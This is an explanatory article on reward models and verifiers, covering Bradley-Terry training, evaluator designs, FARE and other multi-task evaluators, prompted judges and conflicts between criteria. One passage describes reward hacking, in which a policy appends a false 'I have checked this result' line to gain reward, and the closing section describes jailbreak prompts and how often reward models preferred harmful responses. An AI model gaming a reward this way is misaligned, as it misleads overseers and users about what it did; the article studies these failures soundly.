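# Can one reward or verifier model serve tasks with different success criteria?

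## What reward models and verifiers do, and three ways their tasks can differ

Developers of large language models need more judgments of model outputs than any team of people could supply. For some tasks, a fixed program can judge the output by running code against tests or comparing a final number with the known answer. But many tasks have no known answer, and such a program usually passes or fails a whole solution without locating the error. In their survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) give these limits as the reason for training a model to judge.

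An *evaluator* is any trained model that judges outputs. A *reward model* is an evaluator that scores outputs, with higher scores meant to indicate better quality, and it usually learns from the preferences of people or other models. A *verifier* judges whether an output, or a step in it, is correct. The *policy* is the model whose outputs are judged, and developers may then train it on those judgments. Researchers use these terms loosely, and Liu and colleagues treat "reward model" and "verifier model" as near synonyms.

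Reward models became widely known through reinforcement learning from human feedback, the method behind the first ChatGPT. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the method in three steps. A developer first trains a language model to respond to users' questions, then collects human preferences between its answers and trains a reward model on them. Finally, the developer adjusts the language model so that the reward model scores its answers higher.

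### Learning a score from comparisons

Each training example for a reward model consists of a prompt *x* and two completions, a "chosen" one that an annotator marked as better and a "rejected" one. Annotators sometimes rank more than two completions at a time, and a ranking of four yields six such pairs.

To turn pairs into scores, most developers use the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of comparisons from 1952. It assumes that every item has a hidden positive strength *p*, and that an item's chance of winning a comparison is its share of the two strengths:

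P(1 beats 2) = p₁ / (p₁ + p₂)

Strengths have to be positive, which is awkward for a neural network, so developers write each strength as the exponential of an unrestricted score, p = exp(r). Dividing top and bottom by exp(r₁) then gives

P(1 beats 2) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r₁ − r₂))) = σ(r₁ − r₂)

where σ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Only the difference between the scores counts. With equal scores each completion has a 50% chance of winning; with a lead of 2 points the better one has a chance of about 88%.

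Training looks for the network whose scores make the annotators' actual choices as probable as possible. For a single pair, the quantity to minimise is

loss = −log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected))

If the model scores the chosen completion 2 points above the rejected one, the loss is about 0.13. If it scores the rejected one 2 points higher, the loss is about 2.13, and training pushes the scores hard in the other direction. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the procedure as logistic regression on reward differences.

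The resulting score expresses only how likely annotators are to choose this completion over another one for the same prompt. As Lambert points out, the chosen completion need not be correct, since an annotator who sees two wrong answers still picks the less bad one. Annotators often also record how strongly they prefer it, on a five- or eight-point scale, but developers usually keep only the annotator's choice. Adding the same amount to both scores leaves the loss unchanged, so comparisons alone do not determine the score's absolute level. *From Approximation to Emergence* cautions that the labels also reflect annotators' fatigue, expertise and disagreements about values.

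### Kinds of evaluator

The simplest design adds a scalar head to a language model. This small linear layer takes the model's internal state at the last token of the output (a token is a word or a piece of one) and returns a single number as the score. Scoring is quick, but the score comes without an explanation.

A generative evaluator writes its judgment out. It receives instructions on how to judge, the prompt and one or more outputs, and it produces a critique followed by a verdict. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) writes this as a product of two probabilities, for a critique *c* and a verdict *l* on outputs A and B:

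P(c, l | x, A, B) = P(c | x, A, B) × P(l | x, A, B, c)

Ordinary training checks only the verdict against a label, so it can fully reward a correct verdict that follows a poor critique. If a developer needs a number, the evaluator can write a rating, or the developer can use the probability the evaluator assigns to a word such as "Yes". The instructions can also contain a rubric, which is a written criterion or list of criteria. Lambert reproduces a ten-item rubric for a request to suggest five obscure artifacts for a museum exhibition. Its items range from the hard rule that the answer must list exactly five artifacts to the softer principle that the answer's language should stimulate curiosity.

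Outcome verifiers judge whether a solution reaches the correct final answer. *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021), an early and influential example, samples 100 solutions to each training problem and labels each one correct or incorrect by its final answer alone. Such verifiers are usually trained with the loss −(z log q + (1 − z) log(1 − q)), where *z* is the label (1 for correct, 0 for incorrect) and *q* is the predicted probability that the solution is correct. This loss doesn't compare solutions, so the output can be read as a probability of being correct, though it isn't guaranteed to be accurate. A developer can instead pair a correct solution with an incorrect one and train on the pair. Lambert notes that this produces a Bradley-Terry model, even though the labels come from correctness.

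A step-level verifier, also called a process reward model, gives a judgment at the end of each step of a solution. Its training labels can mean that the step is correct, or that a solution continuing from it is likely to reach the right answer. Liu and colleagues stress that these meanings differ, because a logically correct step does not always raise the chance of success.

Evaluators also differ in whether they are given the right answer. In *CompassVerifier* (2025), the verifier takes a question, the reference answer and a response, and labels the response correct, incorrect or invalid. Much of the task is then matching the response to the reference, such as recognising that 0.25 and 1/4 are the same number. Without a reference, the verifier has to judge whether the response is right from the question and response alone. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) uses both kinds of verifier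 but keeps them apart, because a score that depends on the reference answer cannot be used to choose between responses when no reference answer exists. Its reference-free judge rates understanding of the problem, validity of the reasoning and support for the conclusion, each on a 20-step scale, and the final score is the average of the three.

Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Foundational Automatic Evaluators*, fit most of these jobs into one format. The evaluator receives the original question, a set of responses, and a protocol that states the task and the rubric. It returns a critique, which the protocol may omit, and a judgment. The evaluation is *pairwise* if the evaluator chooses between two responses, and *pointwise* if it gives a single response a whole-number rating from 1 to 5. The five training tasks are pairwise comparison, finding errors in steps, verification with a reference,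 verification without one, and single ratings.

Some developers use several kinds of evaluator together. *GLM-5* (2026), the technical report on the language model of that name, describes a reward system that combines fixed rules, outcome reward models and generative reward models. The stated reason is that each task domain needs different signals.

### Four uses of one judgment

When researchers say that an evaluator faces "a different task", they can mean a different *use* (what the judgment is for), a different *criterion* (what counts as success) or a different *domain* (the subject matter). To see how these differ, suppose a user asks a policy to write 16/64 in lowest terms, and the policy produces four answers. The table shows invented scores for these answers from a scalar reward model whose criterion is a correct answer with sound and brief working.

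| Answer | Working | Result | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Divides top and bottom by 16 | 1/4 | 2.1 |
| B | Halves top and bottom four times, with a sentence on each step | 1/4 | 1.4 |
| C | Strikes out the digit 6 above and below the line | 1/4 | 0.3 |
| D | Divides top and bottom by 8 and stops | 2/8 | −1.0 |

Ranking requires only the right order, so the scores 4, 3, 2 and 1 would work as well as those in the table. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) treats ordering outputs the same way as the true reward as the central aim of reward modeling. It argues that the correct order is enough for methods that sample outputs and optimise over the samples, even if the model doesn't give calibrated probabilities.

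Scoring requires an absolute measure of quality or correctness. A tutoring service might want to show pupils an answer only if it is at least 95% likely to be correct. Knowing that the answer is better than three others isn't enough, since all four could be wrong. The service needs *calibration*, meaning that a given score indicates the same quality, or the same chance of being correct, on every prompt. Developers can also need this when they filter training data. Lambert gives an example with five prompts and four completions for each. A ranking within each prompt is enough to keep the best completion for every prompt, but keeping the best five of all twenty requires scores that are comparable across prompts. In his example, the second rule picks two completions from one prompt and none from another.

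Selection depends on which output the evaluator ranks first. In *best-of-N* sampling, the policy produces N outputs and the system returns the one with the highest score. An evaluator that swapped C and D would do no harm, because neither would reach the user. An evaluator that placed D first would fail, however well it ordered the rest. Larger samples give the evaluator more chances to make this kind of error. At test time, the system in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* ranks 100 solutions and returns one, so a single wrong solution with an inflated score can make the returned answer wrong.

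Training requires the most from the scores, because the distances between them matter as well as their order. In reinforcement learning, each update makes an output more or less likely in proportion to its score, and many algorithms first subtract the average score. The average in the table is 0.7, which leaves A at +1.4, B at +0.7, C at −0.4 and D at −1.7. Training would reinforce A twice as strongly as B, though both are right and sound, and over many updates the policy would drift towards terse answers.

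*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for reward models, tests for this problem with questions that have several equally good answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". A reward model does well on these questions if it scores every correct answer above every incorrect one and the gap between correct and incorrect answers is larger than the spread among the correct ones.

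The policy also changes as it learns, so the evaluator has to judge outputs unlike those it was trained on. Suppose the evaluator gives slightly higher scores to answers that end with "I have checked this result". This flaw might never show up in a ranking of four answers, but a policy in training can learn to add the line to every answer without checking anything. This is *reward hacking*, in which the policy raises its measured reward without doing better by the intended criterion. A reward used for training therefore has to keep tracking that criterion while the policy is optimising against it.

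### The same answers under another criterion, and in another domain

The order of the four answers depends on the criterion, even if the use stays fixed. If only the final result counts, A, B and C pass and D fails. If every step has to be valid, C fails because striking out matching digits is not a valid operation (the same trick turns 13/36 into 1/6). D passes because its one division is correct, even though it stops too early. A ranks above B if shorter answers are preferred, but a pupil who asked for a full explanation would want B first. All four fail if the instruction was to reply with only the fraction.

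No single ordering satisfies all these criteria, so a scalar reward model that sees only the question and the answer has to compromise between them. Sharper conflicts arise outside mathematics. The safety part of Malik and colleagues' benchmark groups one response that does not comply with the user's request with three that do, and the right choice is the one that does not comply. A model that favoured such responses to ordinary requests would judge helpfulness poorly.

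The domain can change while the use and the criterion stay the same. Suppose the user now asks for a program that puts any fraction in lowest terms, and the criterion is still correctness. Answer C's trick, written as code, passes a test on 16/64 but fails on most other fractions. An evaluator that can't run tests has to find this flaw by reading the code. If the user asks for a diagram of the fraction, the evaluator must be able to process images. What makes an answer correct has hardly changed, but the evidence of correctness and the typical mistakes are different.

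Published results often mix these changes. Malik and colleagues divide their benchmark into six "domains", but only mathematics is clearly a subject. Factuality, safety and exact instruction-following are criteria. They also use different methods to decide which answers are right. They check constraints such as "Answer without the letter u" with small programs, mathematics by majority vote and then by hand, and safety with rubrics and human annotation. A reward model with uneven results across the six may therefore be weak on a subject or on a criterion. When a developer takes a reward model trained to rank chat answers and uses it to supply the reward for training in mathematics, the use, criterion and domain all change at once, and a failure could come from any of them.

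### Three positions

Researchers have taken three positions on whether one trained model can handle these differences. The first, held by Xu and colleagues, is that one general evaluator is enough if its training data span many evaluation tasks and domains. The second is that different criteria or domains need separate models because of *negative transfer*, where training on one task worsens performance on another. *RM-OPD* (2026) offers some support for this view by identifying interference between domains as a structural limit of mixed training, although its method then merges specialist models into a single generalist. The third is that one model is enough if it receives the criterion along with the output. For example, Liu and colleagues describe RewardAnything as a reward model that follows plain-language principles supplied at the time of judging.

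## The case that one general evaluator is enough

The argument for one general evaluator is based on the overlap between judging tasks. In the fraction example, answer C reached 1/4 by striking out the digit 6 above and below the line. An evaluator that recognises this as invalid can prefer answer A to C, give C a low rating and name the step where C went wrong. If noticing mistakes is a single skill, training on any of these tasks should help with the others, so training on a task with many labelled examples can improve performance on a task with few.

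A single evaluator would also spare developers from building and maintaining many separate ones. They keep adding domains for evaluators to judge, such as economics, history and the use of software tools. A separate model for each combination of use, criterion and domain would need its own data, training run and updates. Xu and colleagues fault recent open evaluators for specialising in one task and learning from relatively little data. In *Foundational Autoraters*, Vu, Krishna and colleagues (2024) described an early alternative, FLAMe. They trained it on 5.3 million human judgments from 102 tasks, hoping the variety would teach it general patterns of human judgment.

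Some evidence suggests that judging different kinds of output draws on a shared skill. *Omni-Reward* (Jin, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 30 models on nine judging tasks covering text, images, video, audio and 3D objects. Models that were good at judging text also tended to be good at judging answers to questions about images and videos, with correlations of 0.8 to 0.9. For judging generated images, videos and 3D objects, the correlations were mostly between 0.7 and 0.8. These correlations may simply reflect that bigger and better-trained models tend to do better at everything. One result also shows that a model can judge one kind of output well without much general skill at judging. HPSv2, a scorer built for generated images, had the highest accuracy of all the models on that task (63.85%) but reached only 43.41% on text, where the average was 67.32%.

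### How FARE learns five tasks

The main evidence for this position is FARE (Foundational Automatic Reasoning Evaluators), which Xu and colleagues at Salesforce AI Research presented at the International Conference on Learning Representations in 2026. FARE includes two models, one with 8 billion parameters and one with 20 billion, and the larger model uses 3.6 billion at a time. Both perform all five evaluation tasks described in the previous section.

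As with answer C, these tasks can require opposite verdicts on the same answer. Under FARE's prompt for verification with a reference, the evaluator must ignore errors in the reasoning, while under the step-level prompt it must find the step that contains one. Xu and colleagues also wrote a rubric by hand for each source of training data. FARE is therefore general in that one set of weights handles many tasks, but it still needs to be told which task to do.

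The training set has 2.5 million examples. About 1.4 million come from existing datasets with labels from people or strong language models. That material had little verification data, and its pairwise comparisons were mostly about chat, so Xu and colleagues made the rest themselves in two ways:

- They took correct calls to software tools and inserted errors, such as an extra argument or a value of the wrong type.
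- They took questions with known answers, sampled up to 20 responses to each from a pool of 12 models, and graded the responses against the answers. Correct and incorrect responses then supplied both verification examples and pairs.

Coverage remains uneven. Pairwise comparisons make up a third of the examples, single ratings make up the smallest share, and all of the step-level data is mathematics.

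Most of these examples have a correct verdict but no model critique to imitate. Xu and colleagues get around this with *rejection sampling*, in which the evaluator writes several judgments and then learns from those that turned out to be correct. The procedure is a loop:

1. Take a batch of new examples (250,000 for the larger model), with the five tasks in the same proportions as in the full dataset.
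2. Have the current evaluator judge each example four times, with some randomness so that the attempts differ.
3. Compare each verdict with the label. Keep one correct attempt, chosen at random, and discard the example if all four attempts are wrong.
4. Delete the critique from a fixed share of the kept attempts (60% for the larger model), and change their prompts to ask for a verdict alone.
5. Sort the examples from easiest to hardest, according to how many of the four attempts were correct. Fine-tune the evaluator on them in that order, then go back to step 1 with the updated weights.

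If *x* is an input, *y* the kept judgment and π_θ(y | x) the probability that an evaluator with weights θ writes *y*, then the fine-tuning step looks for

θ(next) = argmax over θ of Σ log π_θ(y | x)

where the sum runs over all the kept pairs. The method needs no teacher model and is cheaper and more stable than reinforcement learning, which is how Xu and colleagues could use millions of examples.

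The filter checks only the verdict, so some of the critiques that survive on pairwise examples may be poor. An evaluator that guessed at random between two responses would be right at least once in four attempts 94% of the time. Lucky guesses are rarer on step-level examples, because a solution has many steps to choose from. The evaluator also learns nothing from examples it gets wrong all four times, which are likely to be the hardest ones.

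### FARE against specialists and against its own base

FARE-20B outperforms several larger evaluators with narrower training. In ProcessBench, an evaluator must find the step where a mathematical solution goes wrong. FARE-20B scores 84.4, against 78.3 for Qwen2.5-Math-72B-PRM, a step-level verifier with more than three times as many parameters. In JudgeBench, an evaluator must choose the correct one of two answers in mathematics, code, logic and general knowledge. It gets credit only if it chooses correctly in both orders of presentation, so guessing would earn 25%. FARE-20B scores 64.29, against 60.00 for J1-70B, which learned pairwise comparison and single ratings through reinforcement learning.

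The table adds three benchmarks and two models without any special training as evaluators. The models are GPT-5 and gpt-oss-20B, the general language model from which Xu and colleagues built FARE-20B.

| Benchmark | What the evaluator has to do | Best earlier trained evaluator | gpt-oss-20B | FARE-20B | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeBench | Pick the correct answer | 60.00 (J1-70B) | 59.43 | 64.29 | 84.86 |
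| PPE Correctness | Pick the answer that is objectively correct | 72.8 (J1-70B) | 71.7 | 74.4 | 87.0 |
| RM-Bench | Pick the better answer despite differences in style | 82.7 (J1-70B) | 89.9 | 90.5 | 93.8 |
| When2Call | Pick the right reaction to a request that may need a tool | 56.00 (Atla Selene 8B) | 61.33 | 76.67 | 75.78 |
| ProcessBench | Find the faulty step | 78.3 (Qwen2.5-Math-72B-PRM) | 73.9 | 84.4 | 84.6 |

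Some of FARE's wins look less impressive next to the scores of its base model, gpt-oss-20B. Before training as an evaluator, gpt-oss-20B was already within a point of J1-70B on JudgeBench and seven points ahead on RM-Bench. FARE's training added 4.9 points on JudgeBench and only 0.6 on RM-Bench, so nearly all of the lead on RM-Bench came from the base model. The training added much more on When2Call (15.3 points) and ProcessBench (10.5 points), where it turned a deficit against the specialist into a lead. Even these gains are measured against gpt-oss-20B at its low reasoning setting, which Xu and colleagues chose because many uses of evaluators require quick answers. The gains might have been smaller against a higher setting.

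The smaller model's results are also mixed. FARE-8B beats the standard version of Qwen3-8B, a general model of the same size, by 6.8 points on ProcessBench and 15.6 on When2Call, but it does slightly worse on PPE Correctness and RM-Bench.

Xu and colleagues also tested FARE in two practical settings. In one, best-of-10 selection, the evaluator chose among ten answers from a small policy, Llama-3.1-8B. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the policy alone solved 24.70%, and a perfect selector would have reached 53.47%. FARE-20B raised this to 50.83%, achieving about 91% of the possible improvement. On BigCodeBench, a programming benchmark, it achieved only about 40% of the possible improvement. Evaluator training mattered on MATH, because when both models wrote critiques, selection by FARE-20B reached 49.85% and selection by gpt-oss-20B reached only 29.83%.

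The other setting was reinforcement learning. FARE-20B supplied the reward by comparing a policy's answers with reference answers on questions from mathematics, chemistry and other subjects. The policy's average score on six reasoning benchmarks rose from 34.3 to 45.2. This was 14.1% (about 5.6 points) higher than when a string-matching program supplied the reward, and 9.4% (about 3.9 points) higher than with General-Verifier, a model trained on verification data from the same source as the questions.

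The second comparison supports the case for a general evaluator, since a broad evaluator beat a specialist in the specialist's own domain. However, Xu and colleagues did not compare FARE with its base model, gpt-oss-20B, as the source of reward. On the harder part of VerifyBench, which tests verification against a reference answer, gpt-oss-20B scores 83.60 and FARE-20B scores 85.10, so the base model may account for much of the advantage here too.

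### Breadth, or simply more data

FARE combines a capable base model, a lot of data and a wide range of tasks. Xu and colleagues don't report a comparison with the same base model trained on a single task with the same number of examples, which would show what the range of tasks contributed. The experiments in their appendix vary other parts of the training setup, such as the order of examples and the share without critiques. FARE therefore shows that one model can learn five tasks well, but not whether learning them together made it better at any of them.

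The same experiments suggest that the best training setup differs slightly between tasks. For the 8-billion-parameter model, sorting examples from easy to hard raised the ProcessBench score from 53.43 to 58.03 but lowered the pairwise average by a third of a point. ProcessBench scores were highest when 40% of the examples had no critique, while pairwise scores were highest at 70%. Compromising between tasks in training lowers scores only a little, but the best way to run the finished model also varies by task. If FARE-20B gives its verdict without writing anything first, its When2Call score rises from 76.67 to 89.11 and its ProcessBench score falls from 84.4 to 73.3.

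FARE is also weaker on the task with the fewest training examples. Its single ratings of chat answers have an average correlation of 0.633 with human ratings, compared with 0.699 for LMUnit-70B, a larger evaluator.

Better evidence about breadth comes from evaluators of images and video. In *Unified Reward Model for Multimodal Understanding and Generation*, Wang, Zang and colleagues (2025) trained an evaluator called UnifiedReward on about 236,000 examples from four tasks. The tasks were judging generated images, generated videos, written answers to questions about images, and written answers to questions about videos. They also trained the same 7-billion-parameter base model on each task separately. Because joint training involves more updates to the weights, they trained additional single-task versions with repeated passes through their data until the number of updates matched.

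The joint model still scored higher on every task, with 66.1 against 49.0 on answers about images, 84.0 against 75.5 on answers about videos, 70.9 against 65.0 on generated images, and 79.3 against 63.1 on generated videos. Training on one task also helped with the others. An evaluator trained only to judge answers about images scored 61.5 on answers about videos, compared with 48.2 for the base model.

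Wang and colleagues conclude that the advantage doesn't come only from more data or longer training. Their control accounts for longer training but not for more data, because it repeats old examples instead of adding new ones. The joint model saw roughly three to five times as many different examples as any single-task model. A stricter test would give each specialist as many different examples from its own task as the joint model saw in total. The base model scored 48.2 on answers about videos, about what guessing between two answers would give, so some of the transfer may come from learning how to respond to such questions at all. Still, data from related tasks can help a developer who has run out of data for one task.

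The mix of data also matters. In another experiment, Wang and colleagues kept video generation at 10,000 examples and increased each of the other three tasks from 10,000 to 30,000. Accuracy on those three tasks rose, but accuracy on video generation fell from 71.5 to 69.8. It recovered to 72.9 when video generation also had 30,000 examples. Adding data for other tasks can therefore reduce accuracy on a task with few examples, which weakens the hope that such a task will always benefit from shared training.

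Jin and colleagues found a similar pattern with more kinds of output. They trained one base model on different parts of their preference data and tested each version on all nine tasks:

| Training data | Text | Answers about images | Generated images | Generated videos | Average of nine tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 61.39 | 51.89 | 47.35 | 39.70 | 46.67 |
| Text only | 74.30 | 54.73 | 45.38 | 43.86 | 57.13 |
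| Answers about images only | 74.54 | 59.62 | 41.45 | 48.77 | 58.84 |
| Generated images and videos only | 52.28 | 45.83 | 58.93 | 64.84 | 57.50 |
| Everything | 75.30 | 60.23 | 58.35 | 64.08 | 65.36 |

The model trained on everything has by far the best average, and it beats the model trained only on text at judging text. On generated images and videos, it falls slightly short of the model trained on those alone. The gains also depend on which tasks are combined. Training on text and training on answers about images helped each other, but training only on generated images and videos left the model nine points below the base model at judging text. Adding text data to the mixture reversed that loss. Jin and colleagues did not equalise the amount of training, so their averages are weaker evidence that breadth helps than the results for UnifiedReward. The losses on individual tasks are harder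 to explain by the amount of training, because the evaluator got worse after more training of the wrong kind.

### What 15,000 code examples added

One result from Xu and colleagues is awkward for their case that a general evaluator is enough. They trained FARE-20B further on 15,000 pairs of programming answers, about 0.6% of the size of the original dataset, and tested the new model, FARE-20B-Code, on judging generated code, repaired code and test cases. Test cases were by far the hardest to judge, and gpt-oss-120B, a much larger general model, scored only 32% on them. FARE-20B had already improved on gpt-oss-20B by 11.67 points on test cases, and the extra training on code added another 10.48 points.

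So broad training had left much room for improvement, and a little specialised data nearly doubled the gain. The best evaluator for a particular job may therefore be a specialist, even when the general evaluator has already trained on that domain, as FARE had on code. Xu and colleagues present the result as a strength, because a general evaluator gives developers a good starting point for specialists that need little extra data. That is plausible, but they did not report the comparison needed to support it, which is how gpt-oss-20B performs after training on the same 15,000 pairs. They also did not report whether FARE-20B-Code became worse at the other tasks. If it did, a developer who needed to evaluate both code and those tasks would have to keep two models.

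### Prompting a frontier model instead

A bolder version of the position holds that evaluators need no special training. The most capable general models, or *frontier models*, already know a lot about mathematics, law, code and ordinary conversation. On this view, a developer only has to write a prompt that explains what to judge and how.

GPT-5 is the best example in Xu and colleagues' results, scoring 84.86 on JudgeBench, more than 20 points above FARE-20B. It is also well ahead on PPE Correctness. The comparison isn't quite even, since GPT-5 ran at medium reasoning effort and FARE is designed for short reasoning. But the two models are practically level on ProcessBench, and FARE-20B is slightly ahead on When2Call. Developers have released stronger models since GPT-5 came out in 2025. Jin and colleagues also found prompted models ahead of the specialised evaluators then available. Claude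 3.5 Sonnet averaged 66.54% on the seven tasks it could attempt, against 59.69% for an updated UnifiedReward.

*Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* (2026) compares judges of many sizes with several kinds of prompt. It concludes that most specialised judges, represented in the tests by Prometheus 2, are too limited for general use. *PLawBench* (2026), a benchmark of legal work, uses a prompted model to grade answers against rubrics. To choose the judge, its developers had three legal experts grade answers to at least a tenth of the questions in each legal area, then picked Gemini 3.0 Pro over GPT-5.1 and Qwen3-Max because its scores agreed most closely with the experts' scores. A prompt was enough to make a usable legal judge, but choosing the model still required grades from legal experts.

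Many benchmarks check a prompted judge only against another prompted judge. In *JFinBench* (2026), which covers Japanese financial exams, two judges' scores correlated at 0.94, and switching judges changed no model's overall score by more than 1.7 points. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) looks at how consistently judges separate the models they grade. On a carefully chosen set of questions, the reliability attainable with a single judge was 0.746 for a panel that included weak and outdated models, and 0.929 for a panel of six current ones. These figures are encouraging, but two judges can agree because they make the same mistake.

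High agreement can also hide disagreement about failures. *ARE-bench* (2026), a benchmark of research work by AI agents, compares pass-or-fail verdicts from two lightweight models, one from DeepSeek and one from Qwen, on 9,874 items. They agree on 93% of the items, largely because most items pass. Of the 1,764 items that the DeepSeek model failed, the Qwen model passed 648, or 37%. The ranking of the graded models hardly changed between the two judges, so the disagreement may matter little for a leaderboard. It matters more to a developer who wants to know whether a particular answer is good enough. Independent human labels, which would show which judge was right, are still to come.

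Prompting also leaves some mistakes that a small amount of training can fix. *Opening LLM Judges* (2026) reports that fine-tuning judges on 256 human labels raised accuracy from 0.437 to 0.881 on LLMBar, a benchmark where superficial features can mislead a judge. The same training didn't help on JudgeBench, where length doesn't predict the right answer. The value of extra training seems to depend on whether the prompted judge has a particular bias to correct.

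Cost is another difficulty. Grading a few hundred benchmark answers with a frontier model is affordable, but Xu and colleagues' reinforcement learning run alone had 120 updates, each on a batch of 1,024. At that scale, developers have reason to use smaller models, and prompting a smaller model may not be enough. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), an off-the-shelf Qwen3-4B supplied the reward for training a policy. The policy's scores from Qwen3-4B rose quickly, but its scores from the larger gpt-oss-120B showed only limited improvement. Training with a Qwen3-4B fine-tuned on gpt-oss-120B's judgments produced much stronger policies, although gpt-oss-120B also graded those policies.

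## The case for a separate model for each criterion

FARE can pass an answer under one task and fail it under another because its prompt names the task. Many scalar reward models get no such instruction. They take only a question and an answer and return one number, so the score stays the same when the developer's criterion changes. This limit is the first argument for using a separate model for each criterion.

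### Why one score cannot follow two criteria

Suppose a user asks at what temperature water boils. Answer A is "100 °C at sea level, and lower at high altitude", and answer B is "100 °C". A is more correct and B is shorter. The argument has three premises:

1. The evaluator sees only the prompt *x* and an output *y*, and it returns one number, r(x, y).
2. Of two outputs, the evaluator prefers the one with the higher number.
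3. Two criteria can order the same two outputs in opposite ways. Here, correctness puts A first and brevity puts B first.

The evaluator needs r(x, A) > r(x, B) to match the ranking by correctness and r(x, B) > r(x, A) to match the ranking by brevity. It can't satisfy both, and equal scores would match neither. A larger network or more data wouldn't change this.

In practice, training settles on a compromise. Suppose a developer pools labels from annotators who apply their criteria without error, and 60% of the labels judge correctness while 40% judge brevity. For this pair, 60% of the labels then favour A. If *d* is A's score minus B's, the average Bradley-Terry loss is

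loss(d) = −0.6 log σ(d) − 0.4 log σ(−d)

The slope of this loss is σ(d) − 0.6, so the loss is lowest where σ(d) = 0.6, which gives

d = ln(0.6 / 0.4) ≈ 0.41

The trained model scores A 0.41 points higher than the other answer and is wrong on every comparison of this pair that was judged on brevity. Its loss is 0.673, barely below the 0.693 it would get by giving both answers the same score. Collecting more labels in the same proportions would not lower the loss. Two models, each trained on labels for one criterion, could bring it close to zero on this pair.

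The gap of 0.41 reflects the mix of labels, not how much better A is. If brevity labels made up 55% of the pool, the model would score B higher by 0.20. The original scores would also be the same if every annotator had judged correctness and 40% had made a mistake, so a developer can't tell from the scores whether the criteria conflict or the labels are noisy.

Training two models avoids the contradiction, but so does giving one model the criterion as an extra input, which turns the score into r(x, y, c). A single network can also return several scores. Liu and colleagues describe reward models that learn a separate score for each attribute from ratings and combine the scores only afterwards. The argument therefore proves that conflicting criteria need separate scores, but justifying separate models requires something more, such as evidence that the criteria interfere with each other when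 they share a network, or that separate models are easier to work with.

### Pooled labels as a vote

With more than two answers, the compromise can be stranger. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, study what they call *hidden context*, meaning anything that affects a label but is missing from the reward model's input. The annotator's criterion is one example, and the annotator's identity is another. They prove that Bradley-Terry training on such labels ranks outputs by their *Borda count*, named after a voting rule. The Borda count of an output *a* is its average chance of winning a comparison:

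BC(a) = (1/n) Σ P(a beats b)

The sum runs over all *n* possible outputs *b*, and P is the share of pooled labels that favour *a*. The proof assumes unlimited labels on randomly chosen pairs and a reward model flexible enough to give each output any score.

With two answers, the Borda count simply follows the majority. Now add an answer C, "At about 90 °C, normally". It is wrong, and its length is between those of A and B. Correctness ranks the three answers A, B, C, while brevity ranks them B, C, A. With the same 60/40 mix of labels, the shares are:

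| Answer | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Average against the others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

The reward model now ranks B first, even though 60% of the labels comparing A and B still favor A. Adding C moved B's Bradley-Terry score from 0.41 points below A's to about 0.3 points above it, although C is worse than B on both criteria and so has no bearing on whether A is better than B.

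*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) identifies this as a known weakness of the Borda count, which can pass over an option that beats every other option head-to-head. It also points out that the comparison with voting is limited, because an election has a fixed list of candidates, whereas a policy can produce a vast range of outputs and changes as developers collect more data.

Comparisons also don't record how much each choice matters. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most users come from high-income families and slightly prefer not to read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students, but a minority badly need the information. The pooled comparisons favour leaving it out, even though including it would do more good on average.

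Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the average benefit from comparisons alone. Ordinary regression could recover it if users rated each answer on a numerical scale. However, the researchers warn that giving more weight to strong preferences could let a small group with extreme views decide the outcome. Comparisons that mix criteria also fail to record how much worse an answer is, so a label that marks a dangerous answer as worse counts no more than one that marks an answer as slightly too long.

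### When the prompt reveals the criterion

One score can still reflect two criteria if they apply to different prompts. A reward model can favour full answers when a user asks for a recipe and refusals when a user asks for bomb-making instructions, because the prompt shows which criterion applies.

In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic tested this with a single preference model, their name for a reward model. They collected two sets of comparisons from crowdworkers. In ordinary conversations, the workers chose the more helpful of two responses. In other conversations, they tried to provoke harmful responses and chose the more harmful one, which the researchers treated as the worse response. The researchers trained models of seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, on mixtures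 of 42,000 comparisons that ranged from all helpfulness to all harmlessness in steps of 10%.

Bai and colleagues found that models trained only on helpfulness or only on harmlessness did much worse than chance on the other criterion, which suggests that the two often conflict. Models trained on a mixture learned both, and the proportions mattered less for larger models. In another experiment, they gave harmlessness examples ten times as much weight in training. Accuracy on helpfulness fell by 7.4% for the smallest model but by only 1.5% for the largest. They suggest that the models may first identify the kind of request and then score the response accordingly, and that larger models may be better at distinguishing reasonable requests from harmful ones.

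Bai and colleagues also mixed in comparisons of summaries, and the large models judged summaries, helpfulness and harmlessness as well as before. Adding tasks that didn't conflict didn't make their judgments worse. These results weaken the case for separate helpfulness and harmlessness models, although training on the mixture made scores slightly under-confident. But greater size helps only where the prompt contains a clue about what the user wants. The question about boiling water doesn't show whether the user wants precision or brevity, so a model of any size would face the same contradiction.

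Clues in the prompt can also mislead. A *jailbreak* is a prompt designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful response, often by setting helpfulness against harmlessness. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on Anthropic's comparisons, half of which annotators judged for helpfulness and half for harmlessness. They then gave each model pairs of responses to jailbreak prompts, with one safe and one harmful response in each pair. The table shows how often each model preferred the harmful response, and how often it agreed with annotators about which response to an ordinary prompt was more helpful.

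| Training labels and type of score | Preferred the harmful response | Agreed on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only, one score | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only, one score | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both, one score | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Both, range of scores, judged by the average | 32.1% | 66.2% |
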